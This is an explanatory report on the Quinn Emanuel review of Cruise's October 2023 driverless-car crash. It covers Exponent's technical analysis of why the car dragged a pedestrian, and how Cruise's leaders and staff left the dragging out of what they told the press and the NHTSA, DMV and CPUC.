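# The Quinn Emanuel report on Cruise's response to its October 2023 pedestrian crash

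## The crash, the two investigations and Exponent's technical findings

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to the San Francisco company Cruise ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. In the months that followed, three government agencies accused Cruise of leaving the dragging out of what it told them. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had disclosed, and the firm completed its report on 24 January 2024. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and a fixation on press coverage, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

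Cruise was founded in 2013. General Motors bought it in 2016 and, at the time of the report, owned about 79 percent of its holding company, GM Cruise Holdings. Cruise began offering rides in driverless cars in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022. It answered to three regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants and suspends permits for running driverless cars on the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid passenger service, and a company must hold a DMV permit before it applies, according to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety at the federal level and can investigate defects and oversee recalls. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.

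### The commission and the evidence

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Quinn Emanuel took on the review the next day. Its joint clients were Cruise LLC, GM Cruise Holdings LLC and General Motors Holdings LLC, an arrangement that later drew criticism. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages. They interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors, but did not interview anyone from the agencies. They left the engineering analysis to Exponent, a consulting firm in Menlo Park, California. Exponent's analysis of the crash, dated 12 December 2023, is the appendix to the Quinn Emanuel report. Cruise (2024) made both documents public on 25 January through a filing with the CPUC.

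Exponent's engineers inspected the car, a small electric hatchback that Cruise had named Panini, and went through its recorded video and sensor data frame by frame. They also read the police report, the maintenance history and Cruise's own analysis of the causes, and questioned Cruise's engineers. They found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration that morning, but technicians had cleaned the sensors and completed the calibration tests before noon.

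Exponent relied on data from Cruise for its findings and declined to guarantee that the data was complete. It also did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the driving software. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, described Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants and objected to the heavy redactions in the published version, which leave outsiders able to check even less than Exponent could. Cruise had blacked out many paragraphs and figures, and even the number of exterior camera views the car could record.

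### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car, with no one aboard, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand of two lanes, with a human-driven Nissan Sentra in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars started across Market Street. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and walked from the cars' right to their left. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

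The table, like Exponent's analysis, measures time from the moment the Cruise car's front bumper touched her. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in automated vehicle safety, read the first two speeds from Exponent's graph (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*; Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*).

| Seconds from contact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
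|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk in the Cruise car's lane | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane for the Nissan's | about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the approaching Nissan | about 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
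| −0.25 | The automated driving system sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper touches her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car comes to its first stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | The pullover maneuver begins | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded state | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop | 0 |

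The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds, first on its hood and then on its roof, while it veered left across the centerline and back to the right. Its driver braked only after she had come off, 1.07 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, and then fled. The police judged the Nissan's driver "most at fault" and cited both the driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations.

The Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute when the Nissan hit her. Within a second of that impact, the car's tracking of her became intermittent. It eventually braked because it detected an unidentified object in the road ahead, which the software treated as a possible person. By then it had time to slow by only half a mile per hour before it hit her.

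### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that, given the delay in the brake system, the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to miss the pedestrian. At that moment she had just landed in the lane and the car was 21.5 feet from the point of contact. The car requested braking about half a second later.

Exponent used published research on reaction times to compare the car with a human driver. Attentive drivers take on average 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and roughly 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. Braking to a halt from the car's speed would take another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver who reacted only when the pedestrian landed in the lane would therefore have needed at least 2.2 seconds to stop, but would have had 0.78. A driver who reacted when the Nissan hit her, an unexpected hazard,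 would have needed between 3.1 and 4.2 seconds, but would have had 2.9. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too, and that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the automated system had reacted to the Nissan striking her.

The first comparison is safe, since no human driver stops a car in 0.78 seconds. The second is much closer than it looks. Adding the full braking time to the reaction time assumes the car must stop within 2.9 seconds, but that figure is for a car that barely slowed, and a car braking hard takes longer to cover the same distance. Exponent's own deadline for braking accounts for this. Subtracting 0.78 from 2.9 seconds leaves about 2.1 seconds to react, so the quickest drivers in the 2-to-3-second range would just have braked in time. A driver who had seen the woman stranded in front of the Nissan and was expecting trouble,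 with a reaction time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, would have had half a second or more to spare.

Exponent's conclusion is even harder to accept when the driver is a computer. By its figures, an automated system that braked hard at any point in the two seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have stopped before reaching her. The redacted text may contain a reason for Exponent's caution, but the visible figures do not.

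Koopman concluded the opposite, that the car could physically have stopped in time. In its narrowest form, this conclusion depends on the car braking the instant she entered its lane, and Koopman conceded in the later paper that any working system would realistically have some delay. Even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm. Exponent agreed that braking after the deadline but before the actual command could have softened the impact, but did not calculate by how much.

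Koopman's better argument concerns the seconds before the pedestrian was thrown. About 4.8 seconds before contact, the car's predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked whether either path conflicted with the car's route, found no conflict, and carried on. It did not account for what would happen if the two collided. Exponent listed as a contributing factor the failure to anticipate that she might come back into the lane. Some Cruise staff had called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replied that it is quite foreseeable for a pedestrian to be thrown into another lane, and that a design team can make the car slow down even if it cannot predict where a struck person will land.

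The car accelerated from about 5.5 to about 13.5 mph in the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less margin if anything else went wrong. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the car had held 13.5 mph, it would have needed only a little over half the braking distance it needed at 18.4 mph.

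Koopman also sees a possible breach of the California Vehicle Code, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action necessary for that person's safety. Cruise could argue under the second option that no action was necessary, since the pedestrian had left the lane well before the car arrived. Still, speeding up toward someone on foot is difficult to defend as careful driving.

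The underlying dispute is over what to compare the car with. Koopman accused Exponent of changing its standard by accepting the car's acceleration because the machine's prediction was confident, then excusing the collision because a human could not have reacted in time. Yet developers of driverless cars commonly promote them as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. His objection to the finding on whether the collision was avoidable is fair, because a comparison with human reaction times can show whether the car did worse than a typical driver but not whether it did as well as it could have.

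When Cruise released the two reports, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", although Exponent had concluded only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Other companies have since made the same argument. In 2026 Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, criticized Waymo and Zoox for judging crashes by how fast a car reacts once a person or object appears, when a careful driver would already have slowed for the visible risk.

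### Why the car drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. For some collisions, the car made an emergency stop and stayed put. For others, it performed a pullover maneuver to get out of traffic and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state.

Exponent traced the wrong choice to the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. Just before contact, the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The collision software used the latest tracking data to locate the impact, and those data put her beside the car. The software therefore registered a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

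At this step, the software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Its failure to recognize her as a person made no difference here, because it treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user.

A second error then set the car moving again after a stop of about a twentieth of a second. The car was in the outermost traffic lane, next to a bike lane, so it already met the location requirement for the maneuver. But its map had the edge of that lane mislabeled, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still even though it had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

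The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle left camera throughout the dragging. The system briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, and no part of it recognized that a person was under the car. About 3.8 seconds after contact, her body's resistance triggered the traction control. Two seconds later, the software registered that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, treated this as a mechanical malfunction, and brought the car to a halt over the next three seconds. Koopman reads the Quinn Emanuel report as indicating that the maneuver might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

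Exponent concluded that an alert human driver in this part of the crash would have noticed an impact of some kind and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

Koopman objects to the design as much as to the errors. The car sent a request for help to Cruise's remote assistance center in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. Operators connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way. Koopman argued that after any collision that might involve a pedestrian, a car should stay where it is until a human has checked. He suggested that Cruise may have preferred a quick pullover because city officials and residents had criticized its cars for blocking streets. This is a guess, since the published reports give no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

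The absence of any hardware or software fault also counts against the design, because the car worked as built and still moved off with a woman trapped beneath it. The DMV found in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the maneuver had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

### The recall

Cruise submitted a recall report to NHTSA on 2 November 2023, covering 950 units of its driverless software. The *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) located the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which could make the car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after striking a pedestrian lying low in its path. From past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that the defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash, so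 such collisions would be rare at that scale, but Cruise was planning to expand to more cities.

Cruise's remedy was a software update to the same subsystem. The company said that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October if it had had the update. Cruise installed the update in its test cars, which had human supervisors aboard, and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

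The recall addressed the car's behavior after a collision but not how it approached the crosswalk. NHTSA had been investigating both. Its investigation, opened on 16 October 2023, concerned whether Cruise's cars used appropriate caution around pedestrians, and it examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of them involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the collision, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The agency closed the case on 14 January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations, and made no finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough before the collisions.

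## What Cruise's leaders knew and what they told the press

By about 7 a.m. on 3 October, less than ten hours after the crash, Cruise's senior leaders knew that their car had dragged the pedestrian. But the company's press staff spent much of that day telling reporters that the car had stopped as soon as it hit her.

The Full Video from the car's cameras lasts 45 seconds, combines nine views and shows the car dragging the woman. The Media Video, the only recording from the car that Cruise showed to reporters, lasts 21 seconds and ends at about the moment the car reaches her. The times in the table come from the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

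| Time | What Cruise staff learned | What Cruise did about the press |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 10:04 p.m. | | Produces the Media Video |
| 3 October, 12:53 a.m. | | Posts a statement that leaves out the dragging |
| 2:14 a.m. | The Full Video is ready, but nobody receives an alert | |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer reports that the car moved after the impact | |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging | |
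| 6:28 a.m. | The Full Video reaches staff | |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging | Decides to keep its statement and withhold the Full Video |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers show senior leaders their analysis | Continues to show the Media Video into the afternoon |
| 5 October | | Leaves a question from Forbes about the dragging unanswered |
| 13 October | | Drops the "complete stop" line |

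### What witnesses saw on the night

The first evidence came from the road, where a contractor sent by Cruise took more than 100 photos and videos. He saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped, and he photographed the trail of blood. Contractors normally posted their photos and videos to a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, but Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. His pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but it keeps no record of who looked at the pictures.

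Operators at the remote assistance center in Arizona had a view from the car. A Cruise employee interviewed some of them on 10 and 12 October and took notes. One operator had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps". Another had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise's December layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. An agent who had worked that evening told Mathews (2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*) that nobody at Cruise had ever asked them about the crash.

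Apart from the contractor's pictures, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew of the dragging on the night of 2 October. The lawyers also failed to reach four other contractors who had been at the scene, so the finding does not rule out that someone knew. Two employees remembered people discussing the dragging on the overnight video call but could not say who. One of them placed the conversation before 4:00 a.m., so the engineer's message at 3:45 may have prompted it.

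### "Under siege"

Cruise's incident team had set up that call and a matching Slack channel as a virtual "war room". It was meant to establish what had happened and what to do next, but its members soon dealt almost entirely with the press. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. The San Francisco Fire Department had contributed to this by announcing only that rescuers had found a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle". Cruise later counted 165 pieces of coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its biggest spike for any incident. The company was hoping to expand in the city at the time.

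Shortly before midnight, David Estrada, Cruise's senior vice president of government affairs, wrote that the company would "get walloped by media and enemies" if it was too afraid to release "an exonerating video". His deputy, Prashanthi Raman, replied that "we are under siege" and "we are drowning".

Cruise's leaders had a legitimate complaint. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had received a 14-second video from the car that showed the Nissan hitting the woman. Staff slowed it down to make the Media Video, which they showed to one news outlet at a time by sharing a screen, without handing out copies. *A woman was found trapped under a driverless car*, by Rose, Miracle and Kopp for CNN, reported that Cruise had shown them video but, citing the city's investigation, had not released it publicly.

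Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, wanted to show even less. At a meeting that began at 12:15 a.m., he picked camera angles and, according to people who attended, asked for only the four seconds in which the Nissan hits the woman. He also said that nothing should go to the media without his approval. At 1:06 a.m. he sent Estrada and Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, a four-second clip from a single camera. Estrada agreed that it should be the main video if Cruise released one, but Cruise never used it.

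Vogt said he wanted to avoid showing the woman's "traumatic" and "disturbing" injuries. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clip kept the violent first impact and cut the collision with Cruise's car. Vogt did not yet know that the car had dragged her, so the clip is not evidence that he meant to hide the dragging, but it does show that he was willing to omit his company's collision entirely.

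Vogt and Aaron McLear, the vice president of communications, helped draft the statement that Cruise posted at 12:53 a.m. The communications team also wrote background points for reporters, one of which was "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." According to Quinn Emanuel, the team did not know at the time that this was wrong.

### How the news reached the leadership

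Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out overnight from remote assistance data that the car had moved again. At 3:45 a.m. he told the war room channel that the car had stopped almost beside the Nissan and then driven forward "another 1-2 car lengths". When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, Wood replied, "I believe so". At the time, 77 employees were in the channel. The filing reproduces Wood's 3:45 a.m. message only as an image, but the software engineer Dan Luu transcribed it in his notes on the report.

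The Full Video could have settled the question sooner. The system prioritized the car's collision footage and had it ready at 2:14 a.m., but alerted staff only after processing all the car's data, more than four hours later. An earlier alert would have come too late for the first press statement but would have given the company most of the night to prepare a correction.

McLear and the chief operating officer, Gil West, attended the crisis management team's 6:00 a.m. meeting. During the meeting, an engineer privately asked Wood whether anyone had mentioned that the car moved after the impact. "Not yet. I will raise," Wood answered. At 6:25, West told Vogt and five other senior leaders about the movement.

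In the message, as Luu transcribed it, West mentioned the car's movement but not the woman underneath. Vogt replied by suggesting a simulation of how a Cruise car would have driven in the Nissan's place, which he thought "might be quite powerful". West agreed, and suspected that a Cruise car would never have hit her. The exchange shows that Vogt was still thinking about how to win the argument over blame, but it does not prove that he knew at 6:25 about the dragging.

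The senior leadership team discussed the dragging at its 6:45 meeting, and one participant recalled "a whole discussion about the facts". Vogt, McLear and others then considered whether to amend the press statement. They left it unchanged because, as one interviewee put it, "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement".

Smith wrote that the lawyers did not expressly implicate Vogt in the decision not to correct the record, but the report's timeline is more direct. According to Luu's summary of it, Vogt and McLear discussed sharing the Full Video and changing the statement, and decided to do neither. Mathews also attributed the decision to the two of them.

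The worry about credibility made sense only if the dragging stayed secret, and Cruise's staff had reason to doubt that it would. At 6:56 an engineer warned the war room that outsiders could work out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Anyone who had seen Cruise's footage up to the impact could compare it with a video on social media that showed where the car ended up. The Autopian's *GM's Cruise Robotaxi Company Was Terrified Of The Media* (2024) also asked how anyone could have expected the information not to come out.

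### The "complete stop"

McLear confirmed the decision to the press and legal staff at 7:29 a.m. One employee told another in a message that the leaders were leaning toward not sharing anything "unless we're backed into a corner". Cruise kept showing the Media Video into the afternoon to outlets including CBS News, SFGate, KRON4, KPIX and Crain's Business.

The press staff also kept giving the "complete stop" line to reporters after the 6:45 meeting, including those from Forbes, CNBC, ABC News, Engadget, Jalopnik and The Register, and some of them published it. ABC News's *Woman gets pinned under driverless car after being hit by other vehicle* (Deliso, 2023) attributed the claim to Cruise. Engadget reported that the car ran over the woman and "came to a complete stop". CNBC's story, which ran locally as NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco woman trapped under autonomous Cruise vehicle after being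 struck*, stated as fact that the car "immediately came to a stop".

The statement was true only of the car's first stop, which lasted less than a tenth of a second. Any ordinary reader would have taken it to mean the car stayed where it had hit her.

ABC News and CNBC had both viewed footage from Cruise, but the Media Video ended too early to show whether the car stayed still. Reporters had only the company's word on that point, and seeing genuine footage of everything up to the impact probably made them more inclined to accept it.

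McLear believed the dragging was not material to what Cruise wanted to show, which was that the Nissan had hit the woman first. He also wanted to avoid another round of news stories. He later defended the omission in a Slack message, saying Cruise had told its regulators everything and had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

A company may well owe less to reporters than to regulators, as Quinn Emanuel acknowledged, but McLear's argument could at most justify saying nothing. Cruise had already chosen to speak, as Smith pointed out, and part of what it said was false. Quinn Emanuel wrote that Cruise had let the media believe that the Nissan's role was the only fact of public importance, which was "untrue and inappropriate".

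Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarized the lawyers' explanation for Cruise's omissions as a mixture of technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities. Technical difficulties may be relevant to the regulators' briefings, but they don't explain what Cruise left out when it spoke to the press, because its leaders had the Full Video, discussed whether to share it and chose to continue with the shorter one.

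Smith concluded that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. That is hard to dispute for the decision to withhold the Full Video. It is less clear for the "complete stop" line, because the line came from a list written before anyone knew it was false, and Quinn Emanuel did not describe a decision to keep it after the 6:45 meeting. Some of the staff who repeated it may not have known it was false, though senior members of the communications team did.

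### The Forbes inquiry

Carelessness is no longer a good explanation after 5 October, when a Forbes reporter wrote to two members of Cruise's communications team. Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had told him that the car dragged the woman "an additional 20 or more feet". The reporter quoted Cruise's "complete stop" line and asked to see the video in person to judge which account was right.

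Cruise's staff discussed the request and decided not to answer it, again fearing a new round of coverage. They changed their standard reply to say that the company was no longer sharing video and had nothing to add to its original statement. Forbes published its story the next day under the headline "Cruise Robotaxi Dragged Woman 20 feet In Recent Accident, Local Politician Says". It appears to have been the first public report of the dragging.

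Cruise kept the false line in its press materials for another week. On 13 October an employee who was about to send it to another reporter checked with the legal department, and a lawyer replied, "I don't think we can say this". When Cruise did describe the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, it repeatedly emphasized the hit-and-run driver. According to Luu, the post also appears to have included the simulation Vogt proposed on the first morning.

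### The decision to keep the fleet running

At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, engineers and safety staff showed the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements and explained that the car had dragged the woman. Interviewees recalled Vogt saying it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet instead of continuing to look for a place to pull over.

The engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a "hot fix", a quick software repair to help the cars detect people underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. Vogt and West refused because they judged that the data did not justify a shutdown given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event.

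The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) called this way of thinking "poison to the whole industry", because drivers meet unusual events every day and hitting a pedestrian is not even unusual. The article also accused Vogt of declining to push through a fix, but the evidence shows only that he would not stop the cars while engineers worked on one.

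Vogt was probably right that the exact sequence was rare. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and its later recall estimate also implied long gaps between such crashes. But risk depends on severity as well as frequency, and in this failure the car drove with a person beneath it. On the afternoon after the crash, the leaders also had little basis for estimating how often it might happen again. A pause need not have been long, since Cruise announced a software remedy within a month.

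### Who was in charge

At 6:05 that evening, less than 21 hours after the worst crash in Cruise's history, members of the crisis management team learned that the senior leaders had disbanded the war room. Employees were "livid", one of them told Mathews. Some suggested to Bleich that a smaller group keep meeting. He supported the idea, but nobody carried it out, so Cruise had no crisis team when Forbes wrote two days later.

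Quinn Emanuel's main diagnosis was that there was "no captain of the ship". More than 200 employees passed through the war room, too many to manage a crisis, and senior leaders missed important meetings. Cruise had a playbook for its most serious incidents that assigned roles, including an incident commander. At least one interviewee said that staff had "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive", and the lawyers found other facts supporting this account.

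This diagnosis explains Cruise's confused fact-gathering better than its handling of the press. Vogt had claimed the final say over what went to the media, and McLear had passed the leaders' decision to a channel of more than 50 people within 45 minutes of the start of the 6:45 meeting. Cruise was organized enough to hold back the Full Video. Better coordination would have helped the contractor's pictures and the operators' accounts reach the leaders, but it would not have changed the minds of those who already knew about the dragging and preferred not to mention it.

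The Autopian also asked who appointed these leaders and what Cruise's board knew. Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, chaired the board.

Luu partly defended Cruise. He thought the conduct the lawyers condemned was normal among technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been. He saw a clash between that culture and the stricter habits of industries where failures can kill people. Quinn Emanuel's recommendations would move Cruise toward those stricter habits. The lawyers proposed a small, clearly led crisis team that would stay in place until the crisis was over, and trained in-house investigators to gather the facts quickly.

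## What Cruise told each government agency

Cruise briefed government officials in four meetings and one phone call on 3 October. In the meetings, staff followed the company's usual practice with regulators, which was to outline the crash, play a video from the car and wait for questions. Several staff members told Quinn Emanuel that "the video speaks for itself". More than 100 employees had heard before the first meeting that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but nobody from Cruise raised it in any of the five briefings.

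The times in the table come from the report that Cruise filed with the CPUC.

| Agency | Briefing on 3 October | Discussion of the dragging | When the agency had the Full Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m., video call | None | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV | 11:30 a.m., partly in person | None | 13 October |
| CPUC | about 12:30 p.m., phone call | None | 19 October |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m., video call | Yes, once officials asked | Saw it during the briefing |

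The method relied heavily on what viewers happened to notice in the Full Video, which has no sound and shows the dragging in one of nine simultaneous views. Matt Wood, the engineer who had worked out overnight that the car moved again, played it from his home computer over a poor internet connection. He was the only employee at all four meetings. Some of his colleagues first saw the car drag the woman during the meetings with officials.

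Soon after 1 a.m., Estrada proposed showing officials a short clip to "establish clear fault of human driver" and then the wider scene. Raman and Eric Danko, the senior director of federal affairs, argued for showing the longest recording they had, which ran 14 seconds. None of them knew about the dragging yet. By 8:17 a.m. the Full Video was available, but Estrada apparently still planned to show the DMV the short clip as well, and Bleich agreed. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that any agency saw the clip.

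### The NHTSA briefing

Cruise emailed NHTSA at 7:25 a.m. to offer a briefing. An official replied with a list of topics, including the car's movements "leading to the incident and following impact" and whether the car or a remote operator could tell that a pedestrian was trapped underneath. Cruise's staff planned to wait for questions about the pullover maneuver, but the official's list in effect already covered it.

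Six employees met at 9:05 to prepare for NHTSA's questions. According to a colleague's notes, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain it. The group expected NHTSA to ask why the car had stopped and then driven on, and planned to reply that Cruise's analysis was only preliminary. They also discussed where to end the video, and chose to show the Full Video so that nobody could accuse Cruise of "hiding the ball". Yet the talking points also called for Fenrick to tell NHTSA that Cruise had "not identified a fault in AV response".

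Wood played the video two or three times in the meeting, but it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants remembered that he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. They thought he had been distracted. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) also reports that the part showing the dragging did not play, and attributes this to technical difficulties.

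A NHTSA official asked whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. Wood answered yes both times. His second answer was incomplete at best, because the car's software never recognized a person underneath it. Wood may not have known this yet, but his answer could easily have led NHTSA to think the system had recognized her.

Someone then said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Witnesses disagree about whether Wood or a NHTSA official said it first. The remark probably referred to the emergency crew's instruction to keep the car still after its final stop, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had already moved with the pedestrian under it. Three weeks later, when Cruise's lawyers heard that the DMV might suspend the company's permits, they debated whether to tell Bleich about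 the exchange.

At least one of those lawyers, managing lead counsel Andrew Rubenstein, understood that day that NHTSA had missed the dragging. After the meeting, he told a colleague that Wood's video "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". He expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the Full Video. NHTSA sent an upload link at 10:59, and Cruise supplied the video at 1:40 p.m.

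NHTSA did learn of the dragging from that video. On 13 October, one of its officials told Cruise on a call that many people at the agency were concerned "that you didn't stay stopped". In preparing for the call, Cruise's staff had written that they were confused by NHTSA's plan to open an investigation, because the agency had expressed no remaining concerns at the first briefing. But NHTSA had not seen the dragging at that briefing, so its lack of concerns then gave Cruise little reason to expect that it would not investigate.

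### The three written reports to NHTSA

Problems playing the video do not excuse the shortcomings of Cruise's written reports to NHTSA. The agency's Standing General Order required "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", with a first report due within a day and updates after 10 and 30 days.

A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the 1-Day report. At 11:30 a.m. he sent it for approval to Fenrick, Rubenstein and Erik Moser, the communications director. The reviewers made small changes. They replaced "launched" with "deflected" in the description of how the Nissan sent the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, and they cut a line about the car being undamaged. Nobody discussed adding the dragging. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m., less than an hour after Cruise had sent NHTSA the video.

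Quinn Emanuel faulted Cruise for leaving a paralegal in charge with little oversight. This only partly explains the omission, because Fenrick and Moser both approved the draft, as Koopman pointed out. Fenrick had discussed the dragging as the biggest issue a few hours earlier, and Rubenstein knew NHTSA had not seen it. The paralegal's ignorance would not have mattered if either lawyer had corrected the draft.

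Some employees told Quinn Emanuel they thought the order required only an account of the collision itself. The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation at the time, disagreed. Quinn Emanuel also disagreed, and the words "post-crash details" are hard to reconcile with the narrower reading.

After the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, an employee asked why Cruise's report to NHTSA had left out the pullover. Rubenstein drafted an answer for a company meeting on 30 October. He argued that the report only had to notify NHTSA of the crash and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video on the morning of the filing. The second claim contradicts his 3 October message about the video cutting out. Fenrick approved the draft, but Bleich did not use it at the meeting.

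Cruise supervised the 10-Day report, filed on 10 October, even less closely. The paralegal could decide on his own that nothing had changed and needed approval only to add something. He asked three colleagues whether there were any updates to the incident, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no news of the woman's condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, found nothing new in the incident database, and reported no updates, although Forbes had published its story about the dragging four days earlier.

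NHTSA asserted in its *Consent Order* that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. The company did know, though the paralegal who filed the first report apparently did not at the time.

Cruise included the dragging in its 30-Day report because General Motors pressed for it. After speaking with General Motors, Bleich read the first report and asked for a complete and accurate update. Rubenstein objected that Cruise was about to describe the dragging in its recall report anyway. General Motors pressed again, and on 3 November Cruise filed a version with an added sentence, which said that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary", but did not give the distance.

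NHTSA has since amended the order. Companies now have a month to update a report after they receive notice of materially new information on certain items, including the written account.

### The DMV and the disputed video

Cruise had already arranged to meet the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, on 3 October to discuss expanding its fleet in San Francisco. At 8:28 that morning Estrada sent Gordon a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. Estrada had not attended the early meetings about it, but he belonged to the Slack channel where Wood had described it. The summary mattered more because Cruise gave the DMV no formal written account. Cruise believed that the state's collision form with a narrative section applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was running under its deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

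Cruise staff spent 20 minutes preparing to brief the DMV. Fenrick and Wood had just been working on the NHTSA effort, but the talking points did not mention the dragging. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, although the team had decided to play the Full Video.

Bleich and Estrada sat with Gordon in Cruise's offices while Wood presented remotely to eight officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. Bleich later said he had not known about the dragging at the time and had watched the officials' reactions more than the screen.

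The California DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel wrote in one passage that all but one of Cruise's participants remembered the DMV being shown the Full Video, but in another that some could not recall which video was shown. The remaining participant remembered the footage ending at the first stop, as the DMV did. Notes from the meeting record that Wood showed "the video a couple times" but do not identify the video.

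Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and confirmed that he had the Full Video and other versions at the time. They also confirmed that he shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which file he played. Wood checked his media player's history and found only the Full Video. This is weak evidence, because he could not remember whether he had used the media player or a web browser.

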